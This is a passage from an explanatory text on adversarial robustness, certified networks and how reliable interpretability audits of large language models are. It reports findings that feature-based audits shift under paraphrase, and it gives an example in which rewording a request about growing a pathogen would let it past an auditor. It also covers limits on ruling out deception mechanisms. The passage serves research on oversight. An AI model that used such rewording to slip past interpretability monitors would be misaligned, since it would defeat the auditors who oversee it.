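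The work of Ilyas and colleagues supports this but also complicates it, because the patterns are unsound by human standards but help the network classify ordinary photographs correctly. Also, an adversarial example doesn't have to involve a distinct bad concept. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, the attack works because thousands of tiny effects add up, which could happen even if each weight reflected a weak but genuine clue.

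Robustness is also far from enough for conceptual soundness. A network that relies on tennis balls can still have valid robustness certificates, as can the mole classifier that relies on rulers.

There is some evidence that certified networks also have more legible gradients. Simran Kaur, Jeremy Cohen and Zachary Lipton reported in 2019 that changing a picture step by step to raise a smoothed classifier's score for some class makes the picture resemble that class, whereas with an ordinary network it only becomes grainy. Smoothing itself may explain part of this, since averaging over noisy copies makes any network's gradient less noisy. In 2022 Mathieu Serrurier and colleagues found clearer gradient maps in networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and trained with a particular loss, and these maps also matched the regions that people consider important. Neither result shows whether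 networks trained with interval bounds behave the same way. A gradient that outlines a dog shows which pixels the network is sensitive to, but not how it gets from those pixels to an answer.

### How far researchers have opened large models

Large language models are much harder to interpret than small image classifiers, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated topics. Researchers therefore train replacement networks, which imitate one layer of a model but use features that each respond to something people can name. An auditor can then check which features are active. By 2024 this worked on models with billions of weights.

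Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such readings survive a change of wording in models from five families. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about growing a pathogen indicated the laboratory meaning of "culture". After a slight rewording, the strongest features indicated workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. In the worst case, replacing one word with a synonym left only eight or nine of the 20 strongest features in place, and a full paraphrase left about two. Other replacement networks were more stable.

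They then adapted a verifier to bound how far a replacement network can differ from the layer it imitates, for any combination of synonyms. Training with this bound reduced the proven difference by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain. Ladner and Althoff think this is partly because GPT-2 is itself fragile, so a faithful replacement will be fragile too. A single synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases.

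Barez and colleagues write that current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does. A team that has examined the most influential tenth of a model's connections should therefore report that it found no mechanism for deception there, not that the model has none. Barez and colleagues recommend backing such findings with behavioural tests and, where possible, formal verification. Verification can offer only limited support for language models, because Ladner and Althoff's verifier handles each layer separately and cannot yet follow a set of inputs through a whole model.
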